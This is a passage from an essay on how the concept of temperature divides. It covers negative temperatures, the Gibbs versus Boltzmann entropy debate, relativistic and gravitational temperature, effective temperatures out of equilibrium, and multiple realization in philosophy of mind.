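4. They made the wells shallow again and let the atoms move.

Like Purcell and Pound's reversal, this inverted the energy scale without changing the arrangement of the atoms. To see the result, the team released the atoms and watched them spread for seven milliseconds. The atoms' momenta were clustered at the values with the greatest kinetic energy the lattice allowed. The cloud also stayed near the top of the hill, where its potential energy was greatest, for hundreds of milliseconds, much longer than an atom takes to tunnel from one well to the next.

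The oldest theoretical example is Lars Onsager's 1949 treatment of vortices, or small whirlpools, in a fluid so thin that it flows in only two dimensions. Their energy is low when vortices that spin in opposite directions pair up, and high when vortices that spin the same way crowd together. Since the fluid has a limited area, there are only so many places to put the vortices, and at high energies nearly all must be in two big clusters. Adding energy then leaves fewer arrangements. This case doesn't strictly meet Ramsey's second condition, because the energy of ideal point vortices has no upper limit. The temperature can still be negative, because that depends on the number of states falling as the energy rises.

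In 2019 two groups, working independently and with different methods, found Onsager's clusters in superfluids made of ultracold atoms. Computer simulations suggest that these clusters form because two opposite vortices occasionally meet and vanish, and sound waves carry their energy to the remaining vortices. With more energy each, the remaining vortices gather into clusters.

Light is the most recent addition. A thick optical fibre guides a finite number of modes, or patterns of light across its width. Light travelling along the fibre can redistribute its power among these modes until their shares are steady. At a negative temperature, the higher modes have the larger shares. This temperature describes how the light is distributed, not how warm the glass is. *Spatio-temporal equilibrium thermodynamics of guided optical waves at positive and negative temperatures* (2025) lists several experiments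 that confirmed predictions of this kind and describes negative temperatures as "now broadly accepted". In *Negative absolute temperature attractor in a dense photon gas*, Ferraro, Mangini and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which the light interacts strongly.

### Two ways to count states

Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures*, argue that every claim to have found a negative temperature rests on the wrong definition of entropy, though they don't question the data.

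They reject the definition used so far, the Boltzmann entropy, in favour of the Gibbs volume entropy:

S_G = k ln Ω

where Ω counts all the states up to a given energy. For a gas the choice hardly matters, because nearly all of those states lie very close to the limit. But Ω can never fall as energy rises, since raising the limit can't remove states from the count. The Gibbs temperature is therefore never negative.

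Dunkel and Hilbert's main argument is that the pressure calculated from entropy in statistical mechanics must equal the mechanical pressure. The first is T × ∂S/∂V, and the second is the energy the system loses per unit of volume when it pushes a wall outwards. They prove that for an isolated system of any size, the Gibbs entropy makes the two agree exactly, while the Boltzmann entropy in general does not.

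Their simplest example is a single quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length L. Its possible energies are E = an²/L², where a is a constant and n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Shortening the box raises the energy, so the particle pushes on the wall with a force of 2E/L. The number of states with energy up to E is Ω = n = L√(E/a). The Gibbs temperature is then 2E/k, and the pressure formula gives the correct force, 2E/L.

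The energy levels get further apart as n increases, so the number of states per unit of energy falls. The Boltzmann temperature is therefore −2E/k and the force is −2E/L, which would mean that the particle pulls the wall inwards.

The same problem affects a gas of very few molecules. The familiar relation E = (3/2)NkT is exact when T is the Gibbs temperature. For the Boltzmann temperature, 3N/2 is replaced by 3N/2 − 1. The Boltzmann temperature of a single molecule is therefore three times its Gibbs temperature, but for 10²³ molecules the difference is too small to detect.

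Braun and colleagues found their negative temperature by fitting a curve to the atoms' energies, and Dunkel and Hilbert show that this procedure yields the Boltzmann temperature. On their view, the Boltzmann temperature combines the true temperature with the heat capacity, and it can be negative while the true temperature is positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013), they add that if negative temperatures are hotter than positive ones, a consistent theory should make this evident from the temperature itself. That is a fair complaint about the Kelvin scale, but using −1/T would address it without changing the entropy.

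### Bodies in equilibrium with different Gibbs temperatures

Frenkel and Warren reply that the Gibbs temperature fails a more basic requirement, the zeroth law, which says that bodies in thermal equilibrium have the same temperature. Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"*, and Swendsen and Wang (2014), in *Negative temperatures and the definition of entropy*, also defend negative temperatures.

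Spins show the failure clearly. Because their energy comes in units, one can find the Gibbs temperature by dividing ε by the Gibbs entropy that the last unit of energy added. With 75 of 100 spins excited, Ω includes nearly all of the 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible arrangements. The last unit of energy added only the 2.4 × 10²³ arrangements with exactly 75 excited, about one part in 5.2 million. So the Gibbs entropy rose by about k/5.2 million, and the temperature is 5.2 million ε/k. Here are the results for two sizes, with all temperatures in units of ε/k:

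| Share of spins excited | Boltzmann temperature, either size | Gibbs temperature, 100 spins | Gibbs temperature, 200 spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 50% | infinite | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 75% | −0.91 | 5.2 million | 3.5 trillion |

At 25% the two definitions nearly agree, and they get closer as the number of spins grows. At 75% they are completely different. If the 100 spins touch the 200, with 75% excited in each, then each of the 300 spins is equally likely to be among the 225 excited ones, so on average no energy flows. The two sets are in equilibrium and have the same Boltzmann temperature, but their Gibbs temperatures differ by a factor of almost 700,000. Cutting a set of inverted spins in half would also change its Gibbs temperature enormously, even though none of the spins would change.

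The Gibbs entropy also gives the wrong equilibrium. If the two sets shared their 225 units of energy so as to maximize the sum of their Gibbs entropies, 81% of the smaller set and 72% of the larger would be excited. With only 300 spins, a chance fluctuation could produce that difference. But the percentages stay about the same with millions of spins, when fluctuations are far too small to produce it.

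Heat can even flow towards a higher Gibbs temperature. Frenkel and Warren imagine an inverted spin system touching a gas with the same Gibbs temperature. The two ought to be in equilibrium, but the spins would lose energy to the gas. Anghel (2015) makes the same point in *The stumbling block of the Gibbs entropy* by writing out the temperatures each system can have and showing that they overlap.

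Swendsen and Wang simulated a similar case. They put 1,000 fully excited two-level objects in contact with 1,000 oscillators that had a Gibbs temperature a million times higher. At each step, the program picked one object and one oscillator at random and tried to move a unit of energy between them in either direction. It used no definition of entropy or temperature. The two-level objects lost energy to the oscillators until only about half were excited, so energy flowed from the lower Gibbs temperature to the higher. Swendsen and Wang got the same curve with five objects and one oscillator. *Critique of the Gibbs volume entropy and its implication* (2015) also uses a two-level model to argue that only the Boltzmann temperature predicts the direction of heat flow.

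A laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion. Abragam and Proctor brought two sets of nuclear spins into contact, one with the least possible energy and the other with the most, and the energy ended up equally shared. According to Baldovin and colleagues, Abraham and Penrose analysed the experiment and concluded that the Boltzmann entropy predicts this result and the Gibbs entropy does not.

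The Gibbs definition also gives the same temperature to some different states of very large systems. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) shows that as the number of particles grows without limit, the inverse Gibbs temperature approaches zero wherever the Boltzmann temperature is negative. In that limit, spins that are 60% excited and spins that are 90% excited both have infinite Gibbs temperature, even though energy would flow from the 90% group to the 60% group.

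Chang's two tests help to show what is in dispute. Both definitions pass the overlap test, because they agree for every large system that people had studied before 1951. The difficulty is with conformity, since the old concept had several parts and no definition keeps them all for inverted spins:

| | Gibbs temperature | Boltzmann temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Always positive | yes | no |
| Exact link to pressure and energy in small isolated systems | yes | no |
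| Carnot's efficiency never above 1 | yes | no |
| Equal for large bodies in equilibrium | no | yes |
| Predicts which way heat flows | no | yes, through 1/T |

The first group seems less central. People used thermometers for two centuries before anyone knew that temperature had a zero, but a thermometer would have been useless from the start if its temperature differed from that of a bath it was in equilibrium with. A defender of the Gibbs definition can reply that this test only seems decisive to people who think mainly about large systems. When rival successors to a concept agree on every familiar case, those cases can't settle which to use, and the same difficulty arises for valued concepts such as welfare.

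### Answers from the Gibbs side

Hänggi, Hilbert and Dunkel (2016), in *Meaning of temperature in different thermostatistical ensembles*, respond to most of these criticisms. They deny that temperature must always predict the flow of heat. They say that for an isolated system, energy is the basic quantity and temperature is derived from it. If the number of states rises and falls repeatedly as energy increases, several different energies can have the same temperature on either definition, and then neither temperature predicts how heat will flow on contact. They are right about such systems, but Swendsen and Wang already exclude them by requiring that the rate at which entropy grows with energy fall steadily as energy rises. Spins meet that requirement, and for them the Boltzmann temperature does predict the flow of heat.

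A second answer concerns two bodies that touch and then separate. Swendsen and Wang argue that the sum of the Gibbs entropies can be lower after separation than it was during contact, which would break the second law. Hänggi and colleagues reply that nobody knows exactly how much energy each body has after separation, so neither is in a state of definite energy, and the entropy stays at its joint value until somebody measures the energies.

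Swendsen and Wang had anticipated this, and ask us to imagine a measurement that doesn't disturb the bodies at all. If the entropy falls when somebody reads the result, it depends on what people know and not only on the body's energy, volume and number of particles. They have a related objection to how the Gibbs side assigns temperatures to bodies in contact. Three bodies in equilibrium can have seven different temperatures, one for each body alone, one for each pair and one for all three together. This would make it very hard to use one of the bodies as a thermometer.

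Hänggi and colleagues also regard two-level spins as a poor test. They argue that no known matter has a strict upper limit to its energy, and that a model with such a limit leaves out most of what real nuclei can do. That's true, but physicists often leave out states that a system can't reach in the time available, as they do with diamond and graphite. Leaving out the vibrations is just as reasonable for the few minutes in which lithium fluoride spins hardly interact with the lattice.

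The best argument for the Gibbs entropy concerns small systems. Experimenters now apply thermodynamics to single molecules of DNA, and Hänggi and colleagues compare insisting on infinitely many particles to insisting on an infinite speed of light. The exactness of the Gibbs entropy is an advantage here, as the particle in a box shows. Swendsen and Wang doubt that thermodynamics applies to anything so small. They have a good answer for larger systems, where the errors in the Boltzmann definition are of order 1/N and so much smaller than random fluctuations, which are of order 1/√N. Detecting the error in a speck of 10¹² particles would take more than 30,000 years of perfect measurements, made once every second. Frenkel and Warren also prove that the Boltzmann entropy meets Dunkel and Hilbert's own consistency condition when N is very large.

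The disagreement about measurement is limited. If a single extra spin is in contact with a large set in which 75% of the spins are excited, it will spend three times as long excited as unexcited. In the Boltzmann distribution, the ratio of the excited to the unexcited probability is e^(−ε/kT), and setting this equal to 3 gives T = −0.91 ε/k. The extra spin therefore acts as a small thermometer that measures the Boltzmann temperature. Hänggi and colleagues agree that this is the temperature in the Boltzmann distribution, but they call it an "effective" temperature of the surroundings. Dunkel and Hilbert point out that a gas thermometer shows the Gibbs temperature instead. But a gas thermometer in contact with inverted spins would drain their extra energy and end up measuring the temperature of a combined system that was no longer inverted.

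Baldovin and colleagues mildly favor the Boltzmann temperature. They call the choice of definition a matter of taste, and say that inverted states are an experimental fact under either definition. They choose the Boltzmann temperature because it changes sign between two regimes that behave quite differently, and because the Gibbs temperature of an inverted system is hard to measure. For large systems the case seems stronger than that, because people mainly want a temperature to predict which way heat will flow, and the Gibbs temperature of inverted spins doesn't predict this.

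### Whether inverted states are in equilibrium

Some critics reject both definitions for inverted spins. Guo (2019), in *Negative Absolute Temperatures*, follows Struchtrup, who holds that these states are unstable and so have no temperature, positive or negative. Guo argues that a system must be able to reach any true equilibrium state by a reversible process, and that a sudden reversal of the field is not such a process.

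A slow change in the field alone cannot carry spins past infinite temperature, but they could get there gradually by taking in heat from a series of bodies, each with a slightly lower 1/T than the last. The later bodies would already have to be at negative temperatures, so this doesn't explain how to make the first negative-temperature body. It does show that nothing about the inverted state itself prevents a system from reaching it reversibly.

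Instability also does not rule out a temperature, as long as a system settles internally much faster than it loses energy. Tea in a vacuum flask has a temperature even though it is slowly cooling. The spins in lithium fluoride settle in a hundred-thousandth of a second and take minutes to lose their energy, so they meet this standard by a wider margin than the tea does.

*Origin of Negative Temperatures in Systems Interacting with External Fields* (2018) raises a different objection, that physicists get negative values because they assign energy and entropy to the wrong place when a system interacts with a magnetic or gravitational field. Even if that were right for spins in a magnet, it wouldn't obviously apply to vortices, whose energy comes from the flow of the fluid around them.

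Anghel replies that inverted states look unstable only because the matter around them can absorb unlimited energy. If every body in a region had an upper limit to its energy, they could all settle at the same negative temperature and stay there. People in that region could build thermometers and heat baths that worked at negative temperatures.

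## Where the concept divides in relativity and out of equilibrium

Temperature is hard to apply to unusual matter such as inverted spins, and also to ordinary matter, such as a cup of tea, when it moves past an observer at a large fraction of the speed of light. In 1907 Planck and Einstein held that the moving tea is colder than the same tea at rest. Physicists accepted this until the 1950s, and since then they have disagreed about whether it is colder, hotter or neither.

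In *T Falls Apart* (2023), Chua argues that the classical concept of temperature doesn't survive in relativity. He says that in classical physics, four procedures jointly give temperature its meaning: Carnot's engine, the thermometer, the kinetic theory of gases and black-body radiation. They all give the same number and support one another, an agreement he calls consilience. For a body moving relative to the observer, in his view, the counterparts of these procedures give different answers or no answer. Since the agreement is what showed temperature to be a single physical quantity, he concludes that the concept applies only in a body's rest frame, that is, for an observer moving with the body.

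### One body, several temperatures

Suppose a body at 300 K, according to a thermometer attached to it, flies past at 60% of the speed of light. Relativistic effects at speed v depend on the factor

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

which is 1.25 at this speed.

A relativistic Carnot engine takes heat from a body at rest, speeds up to match a second, moving body, exchanges heat with it, and slows down again. As in Kelvin's definition, the ratio of the heats should give the ratio of the temperatures. But physicists disagree about how much of the energy exchanged with the moving body is heat. Suppose this energy is 1,000 joules in that body's rest frame. For an observer who sees the body moving, the energy is 1,250 joules, and it also carries momentum because energy has mass.

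Planck and the young Einstein counted 450 of those joules as the work needed to keep the body at a constant speed as its momentum changes, and the other 800 as heat. In letters of the early 1950s, Einstein argued instead that the engine and the body are at rest relative to each other during the exchange, so no extra work is necessary and all 1,250 joules are heat. Heinrich Ott took the same view in 1963. Nearly everyone accepts that entropy is the same for all observers, and here it changes by 1,000/300, or 3.33 joules per kelvin. Dividing the heat by this gives 240 K on the first view (in general, T/γ) and 375 K on the second (γT).

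Peter Landsberg proposed a third rule, that motion leaves temperature unchanged, because a thermometer that travels with the body still reads 300 K. Chua objects that this rule only restates the temperature in the rest frame and doesn't extend the concept to other frames.

Kinetic theory doesn't settle the matter either. It gives a formula for how many molecules of a gas have each momentum. In 1968 Radu Balescu showed that this formula can include almost any function of the gas's speed that equals 1 when the gas is at rest. One choice of function gives a temperature of T/γ, another gives γT, and a third leaves T unchanged.

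The Doppler effect shifts the light that a moving body sends forwards to shorter wavelengths and the light it sends backwards to longer ones. At 60% of the speed of light, a black body whose temperature at rest is 300 K looks like one at 600 K as it approaches and one at 150 K as it recedes. Because the moving body's radiation varies with direction, while black-body radiation is the same in all directions, Landsberg and George Matsas concluded that no universal rule for the temperature of a moving body can exist.

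Each rule also conflicts with something people expect of temperature. Under T/γ, when two equally hot bodies pass each other, each is colder as measured from the other, so the direction of heat flow seems to depend on the observer. Leaving T unchanged avoids this, but the equation linking heat, temperature and entropy then needs an extra factor that depends on speed. All three rules pass Chang's overlap test, because γ is 1 for a body at rest. Familiar cases therefore give no grounds for choosing among them, just as they gave none for choosing between the Gibbs and Boltzmann temperatures.

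Chua offers two ways to interpret this and doesn't choose between them. On the eliminativist reading, temperature is like simultaneity. Two distant events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, and many physicists concluded that simultaneity is not a real physical relation between them. Temperature would likewise not be a physical quantity outside the rest frame. On the pluralist reading, temperature is like rotation. David Malament found two reasonable criteria for whether something is rotating, which agree in classical physics but disagree in general relativity. People can still talk about rotation as long as they specify which criterion they mean, and they could do the same with temperature.

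For a valued category, the choice would have practical consequences. If welfare divided into several successors when extended to some new kind of mind, someone would have to decide which of them to promote, whereas if it didn't apply at all, there would be nothing to promote.

### Wallace's reply

Wallace (2025), in *On Relativistic Thermodynamics*, replies that thermodynamics already covers moving bodies, so physicists don't need to extend it. In the textbook example of a gas in a fixed box, energy is the only conserved quantity that varies. But thermodynamics has long dealt with systems that have several such quantities, such as chemical mixtures, which conserve the number of atoms of each element. In every such system, temperature is the rate at which energy changes with entropy while the other conserved quantities and parameters such as volume stay fixed.

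A gas in a fixed box doesn't conserve momentum, because its molecules bounce off the walls. A body flying freely through space does, if we count its box as part of it. So momentum belongs on the list of conserved quantities, and a small change in the body's energy U is

dU = T dS − λ dV₀ + v·dp

where V₀ is the body's volume in its rest frame, λ is a kind of pressure, v is its velocity and p its momentum. The last term is the work done by pushing the body. A force f acting for a short time dt adds momentum f dt, and the body moves a distance v dt in that time, so the work is v·f dt.

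The temperature rule then follows. Because all observers agree on the entropy, it can depend on energy and momentum only through a combination that is also the same for everyone. That combination is the energy in the rest frame, E₀, which satisfies

E₀² = U² − p²c².

If p stays fixed, a small change in U changes E₀ by U/E₀ times as much, and U/E₀ is γ. So dE₀ = γ dU. In the rest frame, with the volume fixed, dE₀ = T₀ dS, where T₀ is the temperature there. Therefore

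T = dU/dS = T₀/γ.

This is Planck and Einstein's original rule, and it makes the body in the example 240 K.

It also resolves the puzzle about two bodies that each seem colder to the other. Suppose A is at rest, B passes at 60% of the speed of light, and a thermometer attached to each reads 300 K. A gives B one joule of energy and no momentum. A's entropy falls by 0.0033 joules per kelvin and B's rises by 0.0042, so this can happen spontaneously. B now has more energy but the same momentum, so it has slowed slightly, and a quarter of a joule of its kinetic energy has turned into heat. For an observer travelling with B, the same transfer carries momentum as well as energy, so that observer can't predict the transfer from the two temperatures alone, but calculates the same changes in entropy.

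Wallace doesn't dismiss the other numbers. He derives them from a single formula for what he calls generalized temperature, which is the rate at which energy changes with entropy when the added energy itself travels at velocity u. If u points along the body's line of motion, the formula is

T(u) = T₀ / (γ(1 − uv/c²)).

For the body in the example, this gives:

| How the energy is exchanged | Temperature |
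|---|---|
| Without momentum (Planck and Einstein's rule) | 240 K |
| At the body's own velocity, so that its speed stays the same (Ott's rule) | 375 K |
| As light travelling forwards | 600 K |
| As light travelling backwards | 150 K |
| In the rest frame (Landsberg's rule) | 300 K |

Wallace accepts that the procedures give different numbers, and that anyone who starts with bodies at rest and looks for the natural extension to moving ones will not find a unique answer. But he rejects the assumption that classical thermodynamics is a theory of bodies at rest, whose concepts need relativistic counterparts. He thinks that thermodynamics defines temperature in general, and that the four procedures measure it only under suitable conditions. He compares temperature to mass. Physicists now usually say "mass" when they mean rest mass, and astronomers usually say "temperature" when they mean temperature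 in the rest frame. He regards both usages as conveniences that leave the physics unchanged.

This is a good answer to the claim that temperature has no definition for a moving body, but a weaker one to the claim that no single number fills all the roles of classical temperature. Wallace's 240 K isn't what a thermometer on the body reads, and it predicts the flow of energy only for exchanges that transfer no momentum. He concedes that this limits its use, since an exchange that transfers no momentum for one observer transfers some for another. The two philosophers agree about what would happen in any experiment but disagree about whether a concept consists of its definition in the best general theory or of the roles it used to combine.

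### Pressure

Chua (2026), in *Putting Pressure Under Pressure*, argues that the problem isn't confined to temperature. Physicists usually treat pressure as the same for every observer, but he finds that this too depends on how one defines it. At 60% of the speed of light, four classical routes to pressure lead to these results:

- Pressure as force divided by area doesn't change. For walls parallel to the motion, the force and the area both shrink by the factor γ, and for walls facing the motion neither changes.
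- Pressure as the rate at which energy falls as volume grows is γ² times its value at rest, or about 1.56 times, if energy rises by the factor γ and volume shrinks by the same factor.
- Pressure calculated from the ideal gas law is 1, 1.25 or 1.56 times its value at rest, depending on the rule for temperature.
- Pressure as stress, the quantity that engineers use for forces inside materials, depends on direction. For a box of radiation, it is 3.25 times its value at rest along the line of motion and unchanged across it.

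These results give less independent support to Chua's case than they seem to. The second assumes that the body's velocity stays fixed while its volume changes. Wallace instead keeps the momentum fixed, and finds that if the box is heavy compared with its contents, thermodynamic pressure equals mechanical pressure and doesn't change with speed. The third depends on how the dispute about temperature is settled. The fourth includes momentum that the radiation carries because the whole box is moving, and Chua notes that it resembles the "dynamic pressure" of a moving fluid, the extra push felt in a wind.

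So the treatment of pressure depends largely on whether momentum belongs among the basic variables. Chua thinks it doesn't. He finds it unclear where the extra work in Planck's account could come from, since two bodies at rest relative to each other exchange only heat. If the box is included, its push on the gas balances the gas's push on it, and the extra term cancels. This is a reasonable objection to Planck, who thought the work had to happen before heat could flow. The objection less clearly applies to Wallace, who already counts the box as part of the body and uses the momentum term to describe pushes from outside.

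### Heat in a gravitational field

Gravity divides the concept of temperature even for a system at rest. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell argued that a tall column of gas in equilibrium must have the same temperature at the top as at the bottom, because otherwise one could run an engine on the difference forever. In relativity, the two temperatures differ, because heat is energy and energy has weight.

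Suppose a small amount of heat Q passes from the ceiling of a room to the floor, a distance h below. It has a mass of Q/c², so in falling it gains energy Qgh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it arrives as Q(1 + gh/c²). If the room is in equilibrium, this transfer can't change the total entropy, because then either the transfer or its reverse would happen spontaneously. So the entropy lost at the ceiling equals the entropy gained at the floor:

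Q/T_ceiling = Q(1 + gh/c²)/T_floor

and the floor must be hotter by the factor 1 + gh/c². At 300 K, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ K for each metre of height, far too little to measure.

Physicists call this the Tolman effect, after Richard Tolman, who worked it out for general relativity in 1930, partly with Paul Ehrenfest. Chua and Callender (2025), in *The Toll of the Tolman Effect*, show that Einstein had derived it in 1912 by an argument much like the one above, before he had completed general relativity. Tolman's version is

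T√g₀₀ = constant

where √g₀₀ is the rate at which a clock at that place runs, compared with a common reference clock. Clocks run more slowly lower down, so T is higher there.

Maxwell's engine still can't run. Using the temperature difference would require carrying heat between the top and bottom, for example through a metal rod. But nothing blocks gravity, so the rod has the same temperature difference between its ends as the gas. The rod and the gas are at the same temperature at every height, so no heat flows.

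The effect breaks several laws of thermodynamics if temperature is what a thermometer reads at each place. The zeroth law requires bodies in equilibrium with each other to have the same temperature, but bodies at different heights can be in equilibrium with different readings. Heat can also flow without any work from a colder upper body to a hotter lower one, if the difference between their readings is smaller than it would be in equilibrium.

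Chua and Callender describe three possible successors to the classical concept:

- *Local temperature* is what a thermometer reads at each place. Einstein called it "pocket temperature", at Ehrenfest's suggestion, because one could carry the instrument around like a pocket watch. It is easy to measure but breaks the laws just mentioned.
- *Global temperature* is the constant T√g₀₀, which Einstein called the true temperature. It is the same throughout any system in equilibrium, so the laws keep their usual form. But no local measurement reveals it, and it exists only where the gravitational field doesn't change with time.
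- *Wahre-local temperature*, from the German for "true", is Chua and Callender's own proposal. It applies only within a region small enough for differences in gravity not to matter. Thermometers can measure it and it obeys the classical laws, but one can't compare its values at distant places.

They don't choose between local and global temperature, although they make a strong case for the global one, because it determines which way heat flows between different heights. One of their examples is less convincing. Someone takes a long block of ice that is lying flat, just at its melting point, and stands it on end. They expect the lower end not to melt as long as the global temperature is uniform, even if the local temperature there is above the usual melting point. But a small piece of ice at the bottom should behave like any other ice at the same local temperature and pressure, so it ought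 to melt. It would be more accurate to say that the local temperature determines what happens to matter at each place, while the global temperature determines where heat goes.

Chua and Callender trace the division to time. An observer measures energy with local clocks, and in a gravitational field identical clocks at different heights run at different rates. Physicists can describe a static system by its local clocks or by one common clock, and each choice gives its own temperature. On this account, the difference between the lower and upper parts of the column comes from comparing measurements made with clocks running at different rates, not from an intrinsic difference between the parts.

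The same rule matters for black holes. According to Stephen Hawking's calculation, a black hole with the mass of the Sun radiates like a black body at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, as measured from far away. Someone hovering near the hole would measure a higher temperature, which rises without limit towards the hole's edge. Physicists treat black holes as hot bodies partly because their laws resemble those of classical thermodynamics. Chua asks whether that resemblance should count for much if the classical laws don't keep their form in relativity, though he leaves open whether a typical black hole can be treated as being at rest. If Wallace is right, this particular reason for doubt disappears.

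### Electrons and ions

Concepts of this kind can also divide at everyday speeds. Chua mentions fast flow in a viscous fluid, where the push on a small surface can depend on which way the surface faces, so no single number is the pressure. This doesn't trouble him, because equilibrium thermodynamics need not apply to such a flow. But physicists often still use the word "temperature" for systems out of equilibrium, sometimes with good reason.

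A lit fluorescent tube contains a plasma, a gas in which some of the atoms have lost electrons and become ions. The free electrons are at around 10,000 K, while the ions and remaining atoms are not much warmer than the room. The electric field gives energy mainly to the electrons, which pass it on to the ions and atoms slowly because they are so light. Even a hydrogen nucleus, the lightest there is, has 1,836 times the mass of an electron, and an electron that bounces off one loses on average only about 0.1% of its energy. Electrons share energy with each other much more efficiently, so in a dense enough plasma they reach equilibrium among themselves long before they reach it with the ions. Similarly, the nuclear spins in lithium fluoride reach equilibrium among themselves long before they reach it with the lattice.

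In that situation the electron temperature is a real temperature. It determines what fraction of the electrons have enough energy to make an atom glow. It also lets us predict that energy will flow from electrons to ions, and that the net flow will stop when the two temperatures are equal. The tube stays cool enough to touch because the gas is thin and its electrons hold very little energy in total.

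In some plasmas, collisions are too rare for the electrons to reach equilibrium. There may be far more very fast electrons than in a Boltzmann distribution, or more energy in motion along a magnetic field than across it. Dividing the average kinetic energy by (3/2)k still gives a number in kelvins, but that number only restates the average energy. Using it as a temperature will give wrong predictions for anything that depends on the fastest electrons.

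### Temperatures from jiggling and pushing

Other effective temperatures come from a relation that Einstein found in 1905. A microscopic bead in water jiggles because molecules keep hitting it, and it drifts if something pulls it. Its diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly the jiggling spreads it out, and its mobility μ is the speed it reaches per unit of force. In equilibrium the two are connected by

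D = μkT.

The same molecules cause both the jiggling and the drag, so the ratio depends only on temperature. Similar relations connect the random fluctuations of many other quantities to their response to a small push. For a system out of equilibrium, one can measure the fluctuations and the response, and define an effective temperature as the value of T that makes the relation true.

A glass is a liquid that has cooled too fast for its molecules to reach their equilibrium arrangement. The molecules vibrate quickly about their positions but rearrange very slowly. In many theoretical models of glasses, the fast motions have an effective temperature equal to that of the surroundings, while the slow rearrangements have a higher one, often close to the temperature at which the liquid fell out of equilibrium. In the simplest of these models, all the slow motions have the same effective temperature,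 and a thermometer that responded only to slow changes would measure it. This effective temperature can be used in much the same way as an ordinary temperature, but only for one range of timescales. In models where different slow quantities have different effective temperatures, the slow motions have no common temperature.

Active matter consists of objects that use fuel to move themselves, such as swimming bacteria or beads with a chemically reactive coating. An ordinary bead one micrometre across, in water at 300 K, has a diffusion coefficient of about 0.5 square micrometres per second. Suppose a coated bead of the same size swims at 3 micrometres per second and keeps its direction for about a second before turning at random. Over long periods, the swimming adds about 3 square micrometres per second to the bead's diffusion coefficient but hardly changes its response to a pull. Einstein's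 relation then gives an effective temperature of about 2,000 K.

This number is useful for some purposes. If such beads are sparse and sink slowly, they spread upwards from the bottom of a container roughly as ordinary beads would at 2,000 K. Over times much shorter than a second, though, a bead swims in a nearly straight line, and Einstein's relation no longer describes its motion. The number also can't be used to predict the flow of heat, because the bead's material and the water around it are still at about 300 K. If someone adds slower swimmers with an effective temperature of 1,000 K, nothing drives the two groups towards a common value, because each bead's speed depends on its own coating and fuel.

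## Whether temperature is one property or many

Swimming beads are far from equilibrium, so it is not very surprising that they have no proper temperature. But systems in equilibrium raise a puzzle too. The air in a room, the electrons in a copper wire, the radiation between the walls and the nuclear spins in a crystal can all be at 300 K, although they have very little in common at the smallest scale. Philosophers disagree about whether they share one property or only the word "temperature". Most came to the question through the philosophy of mind, where the corresponding question is about pain.

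### The argument from multiple realization

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Putnam's 1967 argument in roughly this form:

1. Some mental kinds, such as pain, can have several distinct physical kinds as their realizers.
2. A mental kind that can have several physical realizers is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

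The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The second premise depends on what identity means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains that if having a mass of one kilogram is the same thing as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing can have one without the other. Likewise, if pain were the firing of a certain type of nerve fibre, nothing could be in pain without those fibres. The first premise is partly a matter of biology. Putnam allowed that evolution might have arrived at the same physical state for pain everywhere, but called this "certainly an ambitious hypothesis".

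Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from single mental states to whole sciences. He attacked an account on which reducing a science to physics means deriving its laws from physical laws. This derivation requires bridge laws, which match each kind of thing in that science with a kind of thing in physics.

Fodor's main example is money. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. If the law is true, it covers payments made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description of all these payments would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or", which Fodor calls "wildly disjunctive". Even if the list is accurate, the payments on it needn't form a kind that physics has laws about. Similarly, many events consist of something being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel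 Tower, but no law of nature covers them as a group. Fodor concludes that economics probably doesn't reduce to physics, and that psychology probably doesn't reduce to the science of the brain. He allows that every payment and every pain is a physical event, but denies that the kinds in economics and psychology match those in physics and brain science.

### Temperature as a reply

Fodor opens his paper by listing the molecular theory of heat among the successes that made reduction attractive. In the 1980s, Clifford Hooker, Berent Enç and Patricia Churchland used the same example against him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they and other philosophers pointed out that temperature is multiply realized. It is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas, mean *maximal* kinetic energy in a solid (where the molecules can only vibrate) and something else in a plasma, and even a vacuum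 can have a temperature. Yet the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics is the textbook case of reduction between theories, so a property can be multiply realized and still reduce.

The physics in this list is not quite right. In a hot plasma at equilibrium, the electrons and ions have an average translational kinetic energy of (3/2)kT each, just like gas molecules. So do the atoms of a solid when quantum effects are weak, as in warm lead. The maximal kinetic energy of a vibrating atom is its total energy of vibration, which averages 3kT in such a solid. Gas, plasma and warm lead therefore follow a single rule. The argument doesn't need these examples, though, because diamond, the electrons in copper, radiation and nuclear spins do break that rule.

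The reply counters Fodor's inference from multiple realization to irreducibility, but not Putnam's original conclusion. If anything, it supports Putnam's conclusion, since temperature turned out not to be identical to mean kinetic energy.

John Bickle took the reply further. Some opponents of reduction argue that the realizer of a mental state can change even within one person's brain, for example after an injury. Bickle answers that temperature varies in this way too, because a box of gas at a steady temperature keeps changing its microstate. Endicott (2005), in *Multiple Realizability*, limits this answer by distinguishing *minimal* variability, where the realizers differ but share an underlying physical property, from *deep* variability, where they share none. The microstates of the gas vary only minimally, since they all have the same mean kinetic energy. Fodor's argument requires deep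 variability, and the box of gas doesn't show that a deeply variable property can be reduced. Comparing air, copper and radiation is a better test, provided they really share no underlying physical property.

### A separate reduction for each structure

Another way to answer Putnam is to make the identity claims narrower. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis compared them to statements about a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other unless they refer to different weeks. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

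*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim 1992) develops this into a theory of local reductions. Each bridge law applies only to things with a particular physical structure. For example, if something has physical structure S, it is in pain exactly when it is in physical state P. Creatures with a different structure have their own law. Kim suspects that reductions in science are usually local, even where people believe they have a general one.

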